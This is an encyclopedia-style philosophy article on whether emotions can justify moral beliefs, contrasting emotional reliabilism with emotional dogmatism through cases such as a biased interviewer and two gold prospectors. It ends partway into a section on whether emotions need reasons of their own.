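# Reliabilist and internalist accounts of how emotions justify moral beliefs

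## What it means for an emotion to justify a moral belief

The epistemology of emotion is the study of whether emotions can give people knowledge, or at least justified beliefs, about what is good and bad. Philosophers in the field usually work from ordinary episodes. In *Affective Justification*, Harrison (2021) often returns to one in which a colleague makes an offhand remark, and the person who hears it gets angry and, because of that anger, concludes that the remark was offensive.

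Whether the anger caused this conclusion, whether the conclusion is true, and whether it is justified are separate questions. Anger can cause a false belief, as when the listener misheard a harmless remark. It can also cause a true belief that the listener has no good reason to hold. Someone who gets angry at everything the colleague says will sometimes be right about an insult, just as someone who tosses a coin to decide whether a wheelbarrow is in the shed will sometimes be right. The coin toss comes from Deonna and Teroni's *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* (2025), which treats justification as the condition that rules out being right by chance. Even when the belief is justified, the anger may play no part in justifying it. If someone else in the office has already explained that the remark was a slur, that explanation can justify the listener in calling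 it offensive, whether or not the listener is angry.

Asking whether a moral belief is true assumes that moral claims can be true or false. Non-cognitivists deny this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* lists several who have their own theories of how a moral claim can be justified. Participants in the debate about emotions mostly assume that there are moral truths. Reliabilists in particular need this assumption, since they judge a way of forming beliefs by how many of the resulting beliefs are true.

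A belief is epistemically justified when it is well held with respect to truth. Harrison contrasts this with moral and practical justification. A patient may have a practical reason to believe that an illness will pass, because positive thinking helps, but no evidence that it will. Justification is immediate when it does not rest on the believer's other justified beliefs. A person who sees a small insect on their own shoulder has immediate justification for believing that it is there. A person who hears from a friend that there is an insect on their back does not, because they also need justified beliefs about the friend's eyesight and honesty. Both kinds of justification are defeasible, meaning that further information, called a defeater, can remove or weaken them. Having just taken a hallucinogen is a defeater for the belief about the insect, and finding out that the colleague was reading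 aloud from someone else's email might be one for the belief about the remark.

An emotion is fitting when its object has the evaluative property (the way of being good or bad) that matches the emotion. Indignation fits a real wrong, and fear fits a real danger. Neo-sentimentalists explain evaluative properties in terms of fit, so that a remark is offensive just when anger at it is fitting. On such views, as Gert (2015) describes them in *Moral sentimentalism*, the test is whether the remark merits anger, not whether it causes it. Fit therefore corresponds to truth and does not settle the question of justification. For example, someone who gets angry at everything will sometimes get angry at a real insult, and that anger will be fitting.

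In this literature, "emotional justification" can also refer to whether the emotion itself is justified. Every emotion has a cognitive base, which is the perception, memory or thought that sets it off and gives it its object. When a man defends calling a colleague's remark offensive by saying that it made him angry, the base of his anger is hearing the remark. Deonna and Teroni point out that people usually go on to ask why it made him angry, what exactly the colleague said and with what intention. These questions are about whether the base supports the anger, which is separate from whether the anger supports the belief, although Deonna and Teroni think that only justified anger can support it.

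### The thesis and its attractions

Harrison defends the thesis that emotional experience can give immediate, defeasible epistemic justification to evaluative beliefs. The claim is only that it can, since nobody in the debate holds that every flash of anger justifies an accusation. "Emotional experience" means an episode of feeling directed at something, such as anger at a remark, and excludes moods and long-standing dispositions like irritability. Cowan, in *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness*, calls the same thesis Epistemic Sentimentalism and adds that emotions need not be the only source of immediate justification.

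One attraction of the thesis is that it would stop a regress of reasons. Suppose the listener defends the belief by saying that the remark belittled a junior member of staff and that belittling people is offensive. Someone can then ask what justifies that second belief. If the answer is another evaluative belief, the same question arises again. An emotion that could justify a belief without relying on other beliefs would end the regress, just as seeing the insect ends a series of questions about the insect. Cowan notes that this will interest only those who think justification runs in a line from one belief to the next. Philosophers who think beliefs support one another in a web do not face this regress.

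The thesis also does not require a special moral faculty. Rational intuitionists hold that people can be justified in believing that deliberately causing harm is wrong, for example, simply by grasping that it is self-evident. Critics have long objected that this requires a mysterious faculty of intuition. Everyone already accepts that people have emotions, so a theory based on them adds nothing strange to the account of the mind.

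Harrison adds in the thesis's favour that it would also make sense of the trust people place in their feelings. This is weaker support, since people might be wrong to trust their feelings, and there is a long tradition of thinking that they are. Kant wrote that affect "makes us more or less blind", and later critics have added that emotions bias people, hide evidence from them and come on too quickly. Deonna and Teroni reply that each of these faults has a useful side. Fear on a dark street, for example, may narrow attention to the one thing there that matters.

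Philosophers who accept that emotions are useful in forming moral beliefs still disagree about how. Magalotti (2024), in *Emotional unreliability and epistemic defeat*, sorts them into three groups. Non-rationalists hold that an emotion gives no reason for a belief, though it may direct attention to things that do. For them, the listener's anger leads the listener to go back over the remark and notice the sneer that came with it, and the sneer supports the belief. Perceptualists hold that the anger is itself a reason and, like a visual experience, needs no further reason behind it. Inferentialists agree that the anger is a reason but think that it depends on the reasons the listener had for getting angry.

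None of the attractions explains how a feeling could justify anything. The two main explanations come from opposite sides of a general dispute about justification. Externalists hold that justification can depend on facts the believer cannot find by reflection, such as how often a way of forming beliefs produces true ones. Internalists hold that it depends only on what is within the believer's perspective.

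### Process reliabilism and emotional reliabilism

The main externalist theory is process reliabilism, which Goldman (1979) set out in *What Is Justified Belief?* using counterexamples to older theories. In one, a man called Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of hopelessly confused reasoning. His belief could not have been false, but he is not justified in holding it. Goldman thought the older theories failed because they ignored what causes a belief. He proposed that perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning justify beliefs because they mostly produce true ones, while wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning do not because they often produce false ones.

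A process, in this theory, is any operation in the believer's mind that takes certain states as inputs and gives beliefs as outputs. Goldman has one rule for processes that do not take beliefs as inputs and another for those that do:

- If no beliefs go in, as in simple perception, the resulting belief is justified when the process is reliable, that is, when the beliefs it produces are generally true.
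- If beliefs go in, as in reasoning, the resulting belief is justified when those input beliefs are themselves justified and the process mostly gives true outputs from true inputs.

The rule for perception-like processes applies to the listener's anger if it comes straight from hearing a sneer. If the anger comes from a prior belief that the colleague meant to be hurtful, the rule for reasoning applies, and that belief has to be justified too.

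Goldman gives no figure for how reliable a process must be, and says the ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point. The process need not be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also need not know that the belief is justified or be able to say why. People may still be justified in believing something after they forget the good evidence that first convinced them, and small children and animals can have justified beliefs without any views about where their beliefs come from.

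One of Goldman's cases led him to change the theory. Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him a made-up story that he had amnesia at that age and that these memories are false. Jones keeps believing them anyway. His memory is reliable, yet he does not seem justified. Goldman therefore added that a belief is justified only if no other reliable process available to the believer would have led them to give it up. Jones fails this condition because he could have thought through what his parents told him and given up his belief. The condition gives reliabilists an account of defeaters, though Goldman admitted that "available" is vague.

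Goldman's list of bad processes includes "reliance on emotional attachment". But believing out of fondness that a friend is innocent is a different process from believing out of anger that a remark is offensive, so the list does not settle whether the second belief is justified. For a reliabilist, how often each emotional process leads to true beliefs is a factual question.

Harrison applies the theory to emotions. According to emotional reliabilism, an emotion can give an evaluative belief immediate, defeasible justification if and only if basing such beliefs on emotions is a reliable process. Suppose someone gets angry at a hundred remarks in a year, concludes each time that the remark was offensive, and is right about eighty of them. If 80 percent is reliable enough, all hundred beliefs have some justification, including the twenty false ones, unless there is a defeater. If the person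 had been right about only thirty, none of the beliefs would be justified in this way, including the thirty true ones.

Emotional reliabilists hold that an emotion justifies a moral belief if and only if the emotion is reliable. On this view, reliability is both sufficient and necessary for an emotion to justify a belief. A critic can dispute either claim without disputing the other.

The process can go wrong at two stages. The emotion may arise when nothing offensive has happened, or the person may draw a bad conclusion from a fitting emotion. Harrison's definition covers the whole route from emotion to belief and requires that the emotions themselves respond reliably to evaluative properties. Cowan's version places the reliability earlier. For Cowan's reliabilist, a person has immediate justification for believing something when a reliable process has given them an experience with that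 content. Here the emotion is the believer's evidence, and reliability explains why it is good evidence. On Goldman's original theory, any reliable process in the believer's mind can justify a belief, whether or not it includes a feeling.

### Emotional dogmatism

Harrison builds the main internalist account on phenomenal conservatism, a theory associated with Michael Huemer. According to this theory, if something seems true to a person, then, in the absence of defeaters, the person has at least some justification for believing it. A seeming is different from a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length still look unequal to people who have measured them and believe they are equal.

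An emotion can persist even when the person knows it is mistaken. Deonna and Teroni describe an adult who takes offence when a child says that they look old. The adult knows that the child has only stated a fact, but cannot help being angry. The remark still seems offensive, and the adult's knowledge that it was not is a defeater for the belief that it was.

Emotional dogmatism applies the general theory to such seemings. If a person's emotional experience makes it seem to them that something has an evaluative property, then, in the absence of defeaters, they have at least some justification for believing that it has that property. Brogaard and Chudnoff (2016), who reject the view in *Against Emotional Dogmatism*, state it in nearly the same terms and stress that this justification must not depend on having justification for any other proposition. So if the listener's anger makes the remark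 seem offensive, and nothing they are aware of counts against this, they have at least some justification for believing that it is offensive, without first having to establish that their anger is trustworthy.

Emotional reliabilism gives a necessary and sufficient condition, while emotional dogmatism, as Harrison states it, gives only a sufficient one. A dogmatist can therefore allow that people also get justified moral beliefs from testimony or argument, or even from emotions in some other way. But a dogmatist cannot allow that an emotion could make something seem wrong, with no defeater present, yet give no justification. Critics look for counterexamples of this kind.

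Deonna and Teroni compare the accounts using the example of fear on the way home late at night. For the externalist, the fear justifies the judgment that the situation is threatening if the alertness that comes with fear leads to many more true judgments about threats than false ones. For the dogmatist, the fear justifies the judgment because the situation seems threatening to the person who is afraid. For a justified judgment to amount to knowledge, the externalist requires that it be true, while the dogmatist requires that the fear make the person aware of a threat, which requires the situation to be as it seems.

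The two accounts differ most clearly over people with bad tempers. Deonna and Teroni imagine an irascible man who knows that he is irascible and goes to anger management classes every week. On either account he has a defeater, so his anger alone does not justify his judgment that someone has offended him. Now suppose he has never noticed his temper and angrily refuses to attend classes. If his anger is unreliable, a reliabilist will say that his judgments are unjustified. A dogmatist can say this only if something within the man's own perspective counts against them, and there may be nothing. Deonna and Teroni suspect that he has a defeater anyway, and doubt that dogmatists can accept this without becoming externalists. They also think that reliabilism would leave a great many emotional judgments unjustified, because emotions frequently distort how we see things, as when fear makes us see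 threats everywhere.

### Two kinds of internalism

Internalists disagree about what counts as internal. Feldman and Conee (2001), in *Internalism Defended*, distinguish two positions. Accessibilists hold that a person's justification depends only on things the person has special access to, usually by introspection or reflection. Mentalists hold that it depends only on the person's mental states, events and conditions, including stored ones such as memories not currently in mind. Feldman and Conee are mentalists, and the main consequence they draw is that two people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in the same beliefs to the same extent.

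Suppose two new employees in different offices have exactly the same thoughts, memories and feelings, and each gets angry on seeing a colleague sneer. In the first office a sneer nearly always expresses contempt, but in the second it is a running joke that nobody has explained to the newcomer. A mentalist must say that the two are equally justified in believing that the sneer was offensive. A reliabilist can say that only the first is justified, if anger at sneers is a good guide to offence in the first office but not in the second.

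Feldman and Conee use several pairs of cases to argue that differences in justification generally come from differences in the mind. In one pair, Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby and believe that it is very warm today because yesterday's newspaper forecast it. When Bob goes outside and feels the heat, his belief becomes better justified than Ray's. The heat made this difference only once he felt it. Feldman and Conee grant that such cases support their view but don't prove it. A reliabilist can instead say that Bob's belief is better justified because feeling the heat is a more reliable way to find out how warm it is than reading yesterday's forecast.

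Accessibilism and mentalism seem to count the same things towards justification as long as people can become aware of everything in their minds that matters to it. Littlejohn points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* that they may not be able to. Suppose that the listener once heard the same colleague mock someone in the same tone, and that this memory contributes to the anger but the listener cannot recall it. A mentalist can count the memory in favour of the belief, whereas an accessibilist can count only the felt anger and the words of the remark. Emotional dogmatism fits either position in the ordinary case, because a felt emotion is a mental state that the person can usually notice.

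Littlejohn also explains that philosophers define externalism as the denial that justification depends wholly on internal conditions. A theory that requires both a felt emotion and a reliable process, such as Cowan's version of reliabilism, is therefore externalist.

### Accuracy and justification

Accuracy is a feature of outputs. Someone who knew the right answers could score a list of verdicts about which remarks were offensive without knowing whether the verdicts came from an angry listener, a coin or a machine that believes nothing. Justification is a feature of beliefs and of how people hold them. Nelson's mathematical belief is accurate but unjustified. Someone who trusts a normally truthful witness on the one occasion when the witness lies has a justified but inaccurate belief.

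Reliabilists tie justification to accuracy more closely than dogmatists do, because they define a good process by how accurate its beliefs are over many occasions. But a high accuracy score is still not the same as justification for them. Goldman's rules apply to beliefs, so the question of justification arises only once something believes the verdicts. A believer like Jones can also lose justification through a defeater while their beliefs remain accurate.

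A person can also have good reasons for a belief but not hold it because of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives the example of the American football coach Mike Ditka, who has excellent reasons to believe that the Chicago Bears will win, including their superior defence, but believes it out of wishful thinking. Philosophers say that he has propositional justification, meaning that there is good support for the belief, but lacks doxastic justification, meaning that he does not hold the belief because of that support. Harrison states both accounts of emotion mainly in terms of propositional justification, while most of Goldman's 1979 paper concerns beliefs that people actually hold. The distinction also applies to the office example. A listener may feel anger that makes the remark seem offensive, yet believe that it was offensive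 only because they have disliked the colleague for years. A dogmatist would say that this listener has propositional but not doxastic justification.

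## An interviewer's bad feeling: can the feeling alone justify?

A member of a hiring committee interviews a candidate and gets a bad feeling that the candidate is duplicitous. When the rest of the committee ask why, the interviewer can say nothing more. The case comes from Michael Brady, a philosopher who criticizes the idea that emotions justify evaluative beliefs. Harrison (2020) uses it in *The prospects of emotional dogmatism* to test whether a feeling alone can justify a belief.

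In one version of the case, the interviewer is suspicious because the candidate avoids the panel's gaze, talks too much and smirks, and these really are signs of dishonesty. In another, the candidate is a woman and the suspicion comes from the interviewer's unconscious bias against women. The feeling is the same in both versions, and neither interviewer is aware of any reason to distrust it. Emotional dogmatists therefore have to say that both have the same initial justification for believing that the candidate is duplicitous. Critics find this absurd in the case of the biased interviewer. The argument for accepting the dogmatists' conclusion starts with vision.

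### The parallel with seeing

Suppose someone wakes in a pitch-dark, unfamiliar room, and a voice asks whether they believe there is a laptop in it. They have no idea, so they should suspend judgement. Then the lights come on and they see a laptop in front of them. Continuing to suspend judgement would now be oddly cautious. Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, uses this case to show why dogmatism about perception is attractive, before arguing against it. The visual experience seems to justify a belief without needing any justification itself. James Pryor, one of the main defenders of the view, pointed out that if someone demanded "How dare you have that experience?", there would be nothing to say.

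Vividly imagining a laptop would not have had the same effect. Dogmatists explain the difference by how the two experiences feel. According to Huemer, when people see a tomato, it seems to them that one is actually there, but when they imagine a tomato, it does not, however vivid the image. Pryor wrote that perceptual experiences make it feel as if we could tell that their contents are true. Dogmatists hold that this feature gives an experience its power to justify beliefs.

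Several philosophers of emotion think that emotions have the same feature. In Sabine Döring's example, someone is indignant at a caretaker's harsh punishment of a toddler. The punishment seems unjust to this person in the same way that a cat seems to be on a mat to someone looking at it. Christine Tappolet holds that fear both prompts people to believe that a thing is fearsome and gives them some justification for believing it. Adam Pelser also argues that emotions justify beliefs immediately.

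Kriegel thinks the comparison with perception is fair up to a point, and gives three reasons. First, emotions probably evolved as a quick and rough way to keep track of what is good or bad for us in our surroundings, as perception evolved to keep track of other facts. Second, people are passive in both. The interviewer did not decide to be suspicious, just as someone who opens their eyes does not decide what to see. Third, people often move from an emotion to a belief without any inference. The interviewer takes the feeling at face value, without reasoning that they feel suspicious and that the candidate is therefore probably dishonest.

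If this is right, a belief is justified as long as the person has the right sort of seeming and no reason to doubt it. That leaves a sceptic about moral beliefs with little to attack. The over-generalisation objection is that it makes justification too easy to get.

### Two prospectors and one pebble

The standard example comes from Peter Markie. Two people panning for gold look at the same pebble, which is a gold nugget. One is an expert who has learned to recognise gold by sight. The other has no such skill but badly wants to find gold, and this desire makes the pebble look like gold. It seems to both of them that the pebble is gold, so on the basic dogmatist theory both have some justification for believing it.

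Critics say that the theory over-generalises by extending justification to experiences that should not provide any. The wishful prospector's belief happens to be true, so the complaint is only about justification. A dogmatist can add that the expert is better justified overall, because the expert also knows a lot about gold. But on this theory the novice still gets some justification from a mere wish, and the biased interviewer gets some from a prejudice.

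Dogmatists cannot object that wishes and prejudices are unreliable, just as they could not in the case of the irascible man who never noticed his temper. But they can accept that the bad feeling justifies the interviewer's belief and argue that this does little harm, because the justification is defeasible and people often lose it. An interviewer who finds out that they rate women lower than men with the same answers has a defeater, and the bad feeling no longer justifies the belief. Dogmatists can also suggest that our intuitions are too coarse to distinguish a belief with no justification from one with a little justification that is easily lost. Huemer holds that the bad origin of an experience matters only if the person is aware of it.

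### When nobody notices the bias

This reply works for an interviewer who knows about the bias. Harrison tests it on someone who is no longer aware of theirs. A weak-willed woman moves into a community of racists and, wanting to fit in, listens to their propaganda and goes to events that celebrate racist historical figures. Over time she takes on their beliefs, and whenever she meets someone from certain ethnic groups, it seems to her that the person is acting suspiciously. At first she knows that these impressions come from her desire to fit in, so she has a defeater. Years later she has forgotten this and no longer questions them. A dogmatist has to say that her impressions did not justify her beliefs at first but do now, only because she has forgotten where the impressions came from.

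Harrison describes a second case to rule out the possibility that the first seems wrong only because the woman is morally to blame or was careless in her inquiry. In this case, a person who desperately wants to be liked comes to believe that anyone who remembers their name is very fond of them, and feels joy whenever someone uses it. Like the woman, they know at first that this is wishful thinking and later forget. They have wronged nobody and are not investigating anything when they feel the joy, but it still seems odd that forgetting could let their joy justify a belief.

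Dogmatists could also borrow a rule that Huemer once proposed for memory, under which a belief is justified only if the person had adequate justification for adopting it and has been justified in keeping it ever since. The rule deals well with a single belief that someone formed badly and has kept, but it does not help here, because the woman forms a new belief about each person she meets, based on a new impression. It also does not help to object that real racists usually have plenty of reasons to doubt their reactions. As Harrison says, the example only has to be possible, since dogmatism is a claim about every case in which there is a seeming and no defeater.

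A determined dogmatist can still accept the result, since forgetting does sometimes change what it is reasonable to believe. If someone told me last year that the station clock is wrong and I have since completely forgotten, I may be reasonable in trusting the clock today. But long experience with clocks also supports my trust. It is hard to accept that the woman's belief is justified when its only support is the impression that her bias produces.

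The result also matters for action. Harrison points out that whether an action is rational seems to depend on how well justified the person's beliefs are. Someone with a flight at three who is still lazing about at home at one, confident that the roads will be clear, is acting unreasonably because they have no justification for that confidence. If the biased interviewer is justified in believing that the candidate is duplicitous, that helps make it rational to vote against her. A dogmatist could answer that the justification is too slight to support any action. But then it may also be too slight to explain how emotions can lead to moral knowledge, which is what made the theory attractive.

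### Restricting the theory to what an experience presents

Instead of defending the basic theory, a dogmatist can restrict it. The best-known restriction comes from Elijah Chudnoff. When people hear a siren wailing, the wailing that makes their belief true is itself part of what they seem to hear. Not all experiences are like this. Brogaard and Chudnoff give these examples:

- A cat behind a picket fence looks like a whole cat, but the onlooker does not seem to see the parts that the pickets hide.
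- A desk looks to an antique dealer as if someone made it in eighteenth-century France, but the dealer does not seem to see anyone making it.
- A car next to a fire hydrant looks illegally parked to a parking attendant, but the attendant does not seem to see the law.

In each of these cases the person needs other knowledge, about cats, antiques or parking laws, so the justification is not immediate. The siren case has what Chudnoff calls "presentational phenomenology", which these cases lack. An experience has it with respect to a claim when it makes the claim seem true and also makes it seem that the person is aware of a truth-maker, something in the world that makes the claim true. On the restricted theory, only experiences with presentational phenomenology can immediately justify a belief.

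This explains why the wishful prospector is not immediately justified in believing that a pebble is gold. A pebble is gold because of its chemical composition, which nobody even seems to see by looking at it. By the same reasoning, the expert is not immediately justified either, since the expert, like the antique dealer, relies on knowledge as well as eyesight. Both prospectors are immediately justified only in simpler beliefs, such as that the pebble is yellowish.

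Restricted emotional dogmatism applies the same test to emotions. An emotion can immediately justify an evaluative belief if and only if it makes the belief seem true and makes it seem that the person is emotionally aware of a truth-maker for the belief. This fits how some philosophers already describe emotions. For instance, Mark Johnston wrote that "affect discloses evaluative truth-makers".

### Do emotions present anything new?

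Brogaard and Chudnoff argue that no emotion passes the test. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A perceptual experience immediately justifies a belief only if it has presentational phenomenology with respect to that belief.
2. It would be odd to hold emotions to a lower standard, so an emotion immediately justifies an evaluative belief only if it has presentational phenomenology with respect to that belief.
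3. Emotions never have presentational phenomenology with respect to evaluative beliefs.
4. Therefore emotions never immediately justify evaluative beliefs.

The third step needs the most defence, and it depends on what it is to be aware of something. Brogaard and Chudnoff use the example of a greenish-brown toad sitting in a pile of leaves. The toad affects what an observer sees, but the observer becomes aware of it only when it jumps. It then stands out from the leaves, so the observer can think "that is greenish brown" about it. On their account, someone is aware of a thing only if it stands out in experience in a way that makes such thoughts possible.

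They then argue that an emotion does not make anything new stand out. On their view, an emotion is an experience of one's body or mind responding to something, and this response attributes a value to the thing. The person is already aware of the thing through sight, memory or imagination, and of the response, such as a racing heart or alarming thoughts, through bodily sensation and inner awareness. The emotion connects the thing with the response. Elizabeth Anscombe described a child who saw a bit of red stuff on the stairs and asked his nurse what it was. She presumably said it was a bit of satin, but he heard "Satan" and was terrified. His fear did not make him aware of Satan. He was aware only of the red stuff on the stairs, which he had seen before he was afraid.

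Brogaard and Chudnoff deny that any of these other experiences already makes the person aware of the value. They use the example of someone who is afraid of a snake. The person sees the snake move in a certain way, feels unpleasant sensations, and takes the snake to be responsible for them. But to be threatening, the snake has to merit fear as well as cause it. Whether it merits fear depends on what it can do, and a person cannot take this in just by looking at the snake and feeling afraid.

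The argument applies equally to both interviewers. Each is aware of the candidate and of their own unease, but not of the candidate's duplicity, which depends on what she intends and has concealed. The observant interviewer may still be justified, but in the way the parking attendant is, by also knowing what certain behaviour indicates.

Harrison thinks that a dogmatist can resist this argument. The philosopher Jonathan Mitchell thinks that an emotion usually includes a feeling of approval or disapproval that the person experiences as appropriate to its object, and that this explains why most of our emotions make sense to us as soon as we have them. Some people with a phobia of spiders are an exception, because they feel that the spider causes their disgust but not that the spider deserves it. If Mitchell is right, people can feel that something merits their emotion. Harrison also suggests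 that people might be aware of a value indirectly. We see the shape of a notepad partly by seeing where its colour stops, and we might similarly be aware that a snake merits fear by being aware of its fangs and quick movements.

The test requires only that people seem to be aware of a truth-maker, so Brogaard and Chudnoff have to show that fear does not even seem to make people aware of danger. Showing that people cannot tell whether a snake is dangerous by looking is not enough. They say that fear does not seem to make people aware of danger, because a frightened person does not hallucinate an extra object. Mitchell's description of emotion contradicts this, and the disagreement depends on what people find when they attend to their own feelings. Harrison considers intuitions of this kind less reliable and less widely shared than intuitions about whether a belief is justified.

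Brogaard and Chudnoff's second argument does not depend on presentational phenomenology. A dogmatist might say that visual experiences can justify beliefs because they do not change with the evidence, as with the Müller-Lyer illusion. Some emotions also persist despite the evidence. Their friend Ethan, for example, is terrified of flying although he knows that it is safe. But Brogaard and Chudnoff argue that his fear persists because he is being irrational, whereas it makes no sense to call an optical illusion irrational. In a more rational person, the fear would fade in response to the evidence.

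The contrast with perception may be less sharp than this. *Taking the Perceptual Analogy Seriously* (Milona 2016) defends the view that our knowledge of value depends on emotions as our knowledge of the physical world depends on perception. Milona compares fear on a roller coaster to an optical illusion, since in both cases a properly working system gives a misleading result. Irrational beliefs can also distort perception. For example, someone with irrational beliefs about the paranormal may come to hear creaking noises as voices.

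### Harrison's dilemma

Harrison has a different objection to restricted emotional dogmatism. Suppose that emotions can make people seem to be aware of truth-makers. The truth-maker for the belief that a snake is fearsome could be an evaluative property, the snake's fearsomeness, or it could be the non-evaluative properties that make the snake fearsome, such as its sharp fangs and aggressive movements. Harrison argues that the theory fails in either case.

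If the truth-maker is the evaluative property, the restriction excludes nothing. The candidate seems duplicitous to the biased interviewer, and it is hard to see what more it would take for the interviewer to seem to be aware of her duplicity. Both interviewers pass the test, just as they did on the basic theory. Harrison gives a similar pair of cases about embarrassment. A woman feels embarrassed only when she has made a real social blunder. A man with very low self-esteem feels embarrassed when the breeze ruffles his hair or his shirt is a different colour from everyone else's, and he never questions these feelings. Her embarrassment seems a much better basis for belief than his, but both pass the test.

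Emotions with bad causes can feel appropriate to their objects, which is a problem for a dogmatist who might use Mitchell's idea to say that only the good emotions feel that way. In another of Harrison's examples, a normally even-tempered person drinks several more espressos than usual and then gets angry when a friend is a few minutes late. The anger comes from the coffee, but it probably feels like an appropriate response to the lateness. The biased interviewer's suspicion could feel just as appropriate.

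If the truth-maker is instead the set of non-evaluative properties, the biased interviewer fails the test, as they should. The candidate's gender and the interviewer's own bias trigger the suspicion, and seeming to be aware that someone is a woman is not seeming to be aware of anything that would make her duplicitous. But very few emotions pass this test. Fear of a snake and disgust at spoiled milk may pass, but someone who is in awe of a painting or finds a situation funny is often not aware of all the features that make it beautiful or funny. Such emotions could then no longer justify beliefs, although they seem to be among those that a theory of emotional justification ought to cover.

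A dogmatist could relax the requirement. People who are amused can usually point to the comment that made them laugh and its context, even if they cannot explain every detail. Harrison replies that if a vague indication is enough, the biased interviewer can give one too, by saying "there's just something about them".

This reply is inadequate because pointing to a particular comment is more definite than saying that there is something about a person. A dogmatist could require the believer to seem to be aware of at least one definite feature that counts in favour of the belief. This requirement probably would not save the theory. In Brady's case neither interviewer can say anything more, so if awareness of a feature requires being able to name it, the observant interviewer fails to meet the requirement, as does the biased one. If awareness does not require this, the dogmatist needs another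 way to tell what an interviewer is aware of. A biased interviewer may also well find a definite feature, for example by seeing an ordinary nervous glance as shifty.

### Other restrictions

Matthew McGrath proposed that a seeming can justify immediately only if the person did not reach it by an inference-like jump from another seeming. The wishful prospector jumps from seeming to see a yellowish pebble to seeming to see a gold nugget, so the second seeming does not qualify. But Harrison points out that every emotion has a cognitive base. The observant interviewer's suspicion comes from seeing the candidate's behaviour, and the biased interviewer's comes from seeing that she is a woman, so both seem to involve a jump. McGrath can say that the first interviewer's jump is good and the second's is bad. But then the observant interviewer's justification depends on how well what they saw supports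 the suspicion, so it is not immediate.

Markie's own restriction is that a seeming justifies only if it comes from the person's knowledge of how to recognise the thing in question. The expert prospector, unlike the novice, has this knowledge. The observant interviewer may know how to recognise duplicity, while the biased interviewer's suspicion comes from bias. This gives the answers that critics want, but on Markie's account, knowing how to recognise something depends on having evidence about what it looks like. Harrison objects that if the interviewer already has this evidence, it is unclear what the feeling adds.

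Harrison claims to have shown that the available versions of emotional dogmatism fail, not that every possible version does. The restrictions of McGrath and Markie can separate the observant interviewer from the biased one, but they do so on the basis of where the suspicion came from or what the interviewer already knew. That is a serious problem for a theory on which the feel of the emotion is supposed to justify the belief.

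### Why would a feel be evidence of anything?

Kriegel objects to dogmatism about perception as well as about emotions. Why should an experience with a certain feel suggest that the world is one way and not another? Epistemic justification, unlike the practical kind, must have some connection with truth, but dogmatists say that certain feels justify beliefs whether or not they have any such connection. Kriegel thinks this leaves dogmatists unable to explain why perceptual experiences justify beliefs and imagination does not.

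In Kriegel's own explanation of the laptop case, the person sees a laptop and also has a justified background belief that taking such experiences at face value usually leads to true beliefs. Most adults have good grounds for this background belief, because when they reach for their laptop where they see it, they usually get it, which would be a miracle if their eyes regularly misled them. People take the background belief so much for granted that they overlook it, so the experience alone seems to them to justify their belief that a laptop is there.

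Kriegel imagines a man called Jimmy who gets an anonymous letter every few days. Each letter makes a claim about something he knows nothing about, for example that there are 73 species of beetle in Tasmania. Jimmy believes them all. He seems to have no justification at all for this, and more forcefully worded letters would not help. He would need some reason to think that the letters are accurate. According to Kriegel, a person who has an experience but no reason to think that such experiences indicate the truth is in the same position.

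A dogmatist can object that reading a claim in a letter is very different from having something appear before one's eyes. Kriegel therefore looks for cases with real appearances but without the background belief. In one hypothetical case, Mona sees every sphere as a cube and every cube as a sphere, and over time she works this out. One day she sees what looks like a sphere and believes it is one. Dogmatists would say she has some initial justification, which her knowledge of her condition immediately defeats. Kriegel thinks it more plausible that she never had any.

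If someone suddenly feels suspicious of a car salesman and concludes, without looking for other evidence, that he is dishonest, most of us are reluctant to call the belief justified. Kriegel explains this reluctance by arguing that we have learned to be wary of our emotions, because acting on them has turned out worse than acting on what we see. Emotions may make things seem a certain way just as vision does, but we have much less reason to believe they are reliable.

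On this account, the interviewer's bad feeling can justify the belief only if the interviewer has good reason to think that their bad feelings about candidates are usually right. Few interviewers have such a reason, since they seldom find out whether the people they rejected were honest. But the account does not always distinguish the observant interviewer from the biased one. If the biased interviewer has been told for years, by sincere but mistaken colleagues, that they are an excellent judge of character, they would have a justified background belief that their suspicions are reliable, and might meet Kriegel's condition. Kriegel treats this belief as necessary but allows that there may be further conditions, which could exclude this interviewer.

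### Replies on behalf of the feeling

Dogmatists could say that a person need not believe that their experiences are reliable, so long as they have no reason to think the experiences are unreliable. Kriegel answers that this condition could mean two things. If the person must have a justified belief that there is no reason for doubt, then the experience still needs support from another belief, so its justification is not immediate. If there simply has to be no reason for doubt, whether or not the person has thought about it, then the condition adds nothing that connects the feel with truth. Kriegel also thinks it doesn't help to say that the justification is only initial and defeasible, because even initial justification needs a connection with truth.

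A better reply is to ask what justifies the background belief, since requiring one restarts the regress of reasons that immediate justification was supposed to stop. Kriegel admits that dogmatists have an answer to the regress and that the two-part account has none without a further theory, on which the most basic beliefs rest on direct acquaintance with what makes them true. The two-part account may also imply that small children and animals have no justified beliefs. Kriegel is willing to accept this, unlike Goldman.

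Milona's discussion suggests that people also use background beliefs to overrule particular experiences. They know that their eyes are less reliable in poor light, and that their emotions are less reliable when they are drunk or being criticized. A dogmatist can say that such beliefs take away the justification an emotion provides when they count against it, but that an emotion can justify a moral belief without them.

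Milona also argues that emotions tend to become more accurate as people learn more non-evaluative facts. For example, someone frightened by a rustling in the bushes usually calms down on learning that it was the wind. Brady stresses that people who feel afraid or angry usually look for reasons behind the feeling, and concludes that we need something other than emotion to check our emotions. Milona replies that a better-informed emotion can often serve as the check, and compares emotions to guard dogs, which can learn that a visitor is harmless, rather than to alarm bells, as others have.

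A second interview or a call to the candidate's previous employer might correct an interviewer's suspicion in this way. These checks are less likely to work for the interviewer with the hidden bias, who will still know that the candidate is a woman. The same bias may affect how they interpret whatever else they learn about her.

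## An angry colleague asked why: do emotions need reasons of their own?

During a meeting, a man sees a colleague sneer at him. Afterwards he tells a friend that the sneer was offensive, because it made him angry. As in the example of the offensive remark, the friend will probably ask why it made him angry. He might say that he was admitting a mistake in front of their manager when the colleague sneered. If he has no answer, the friend may start to doubt that the sneer was offensive.

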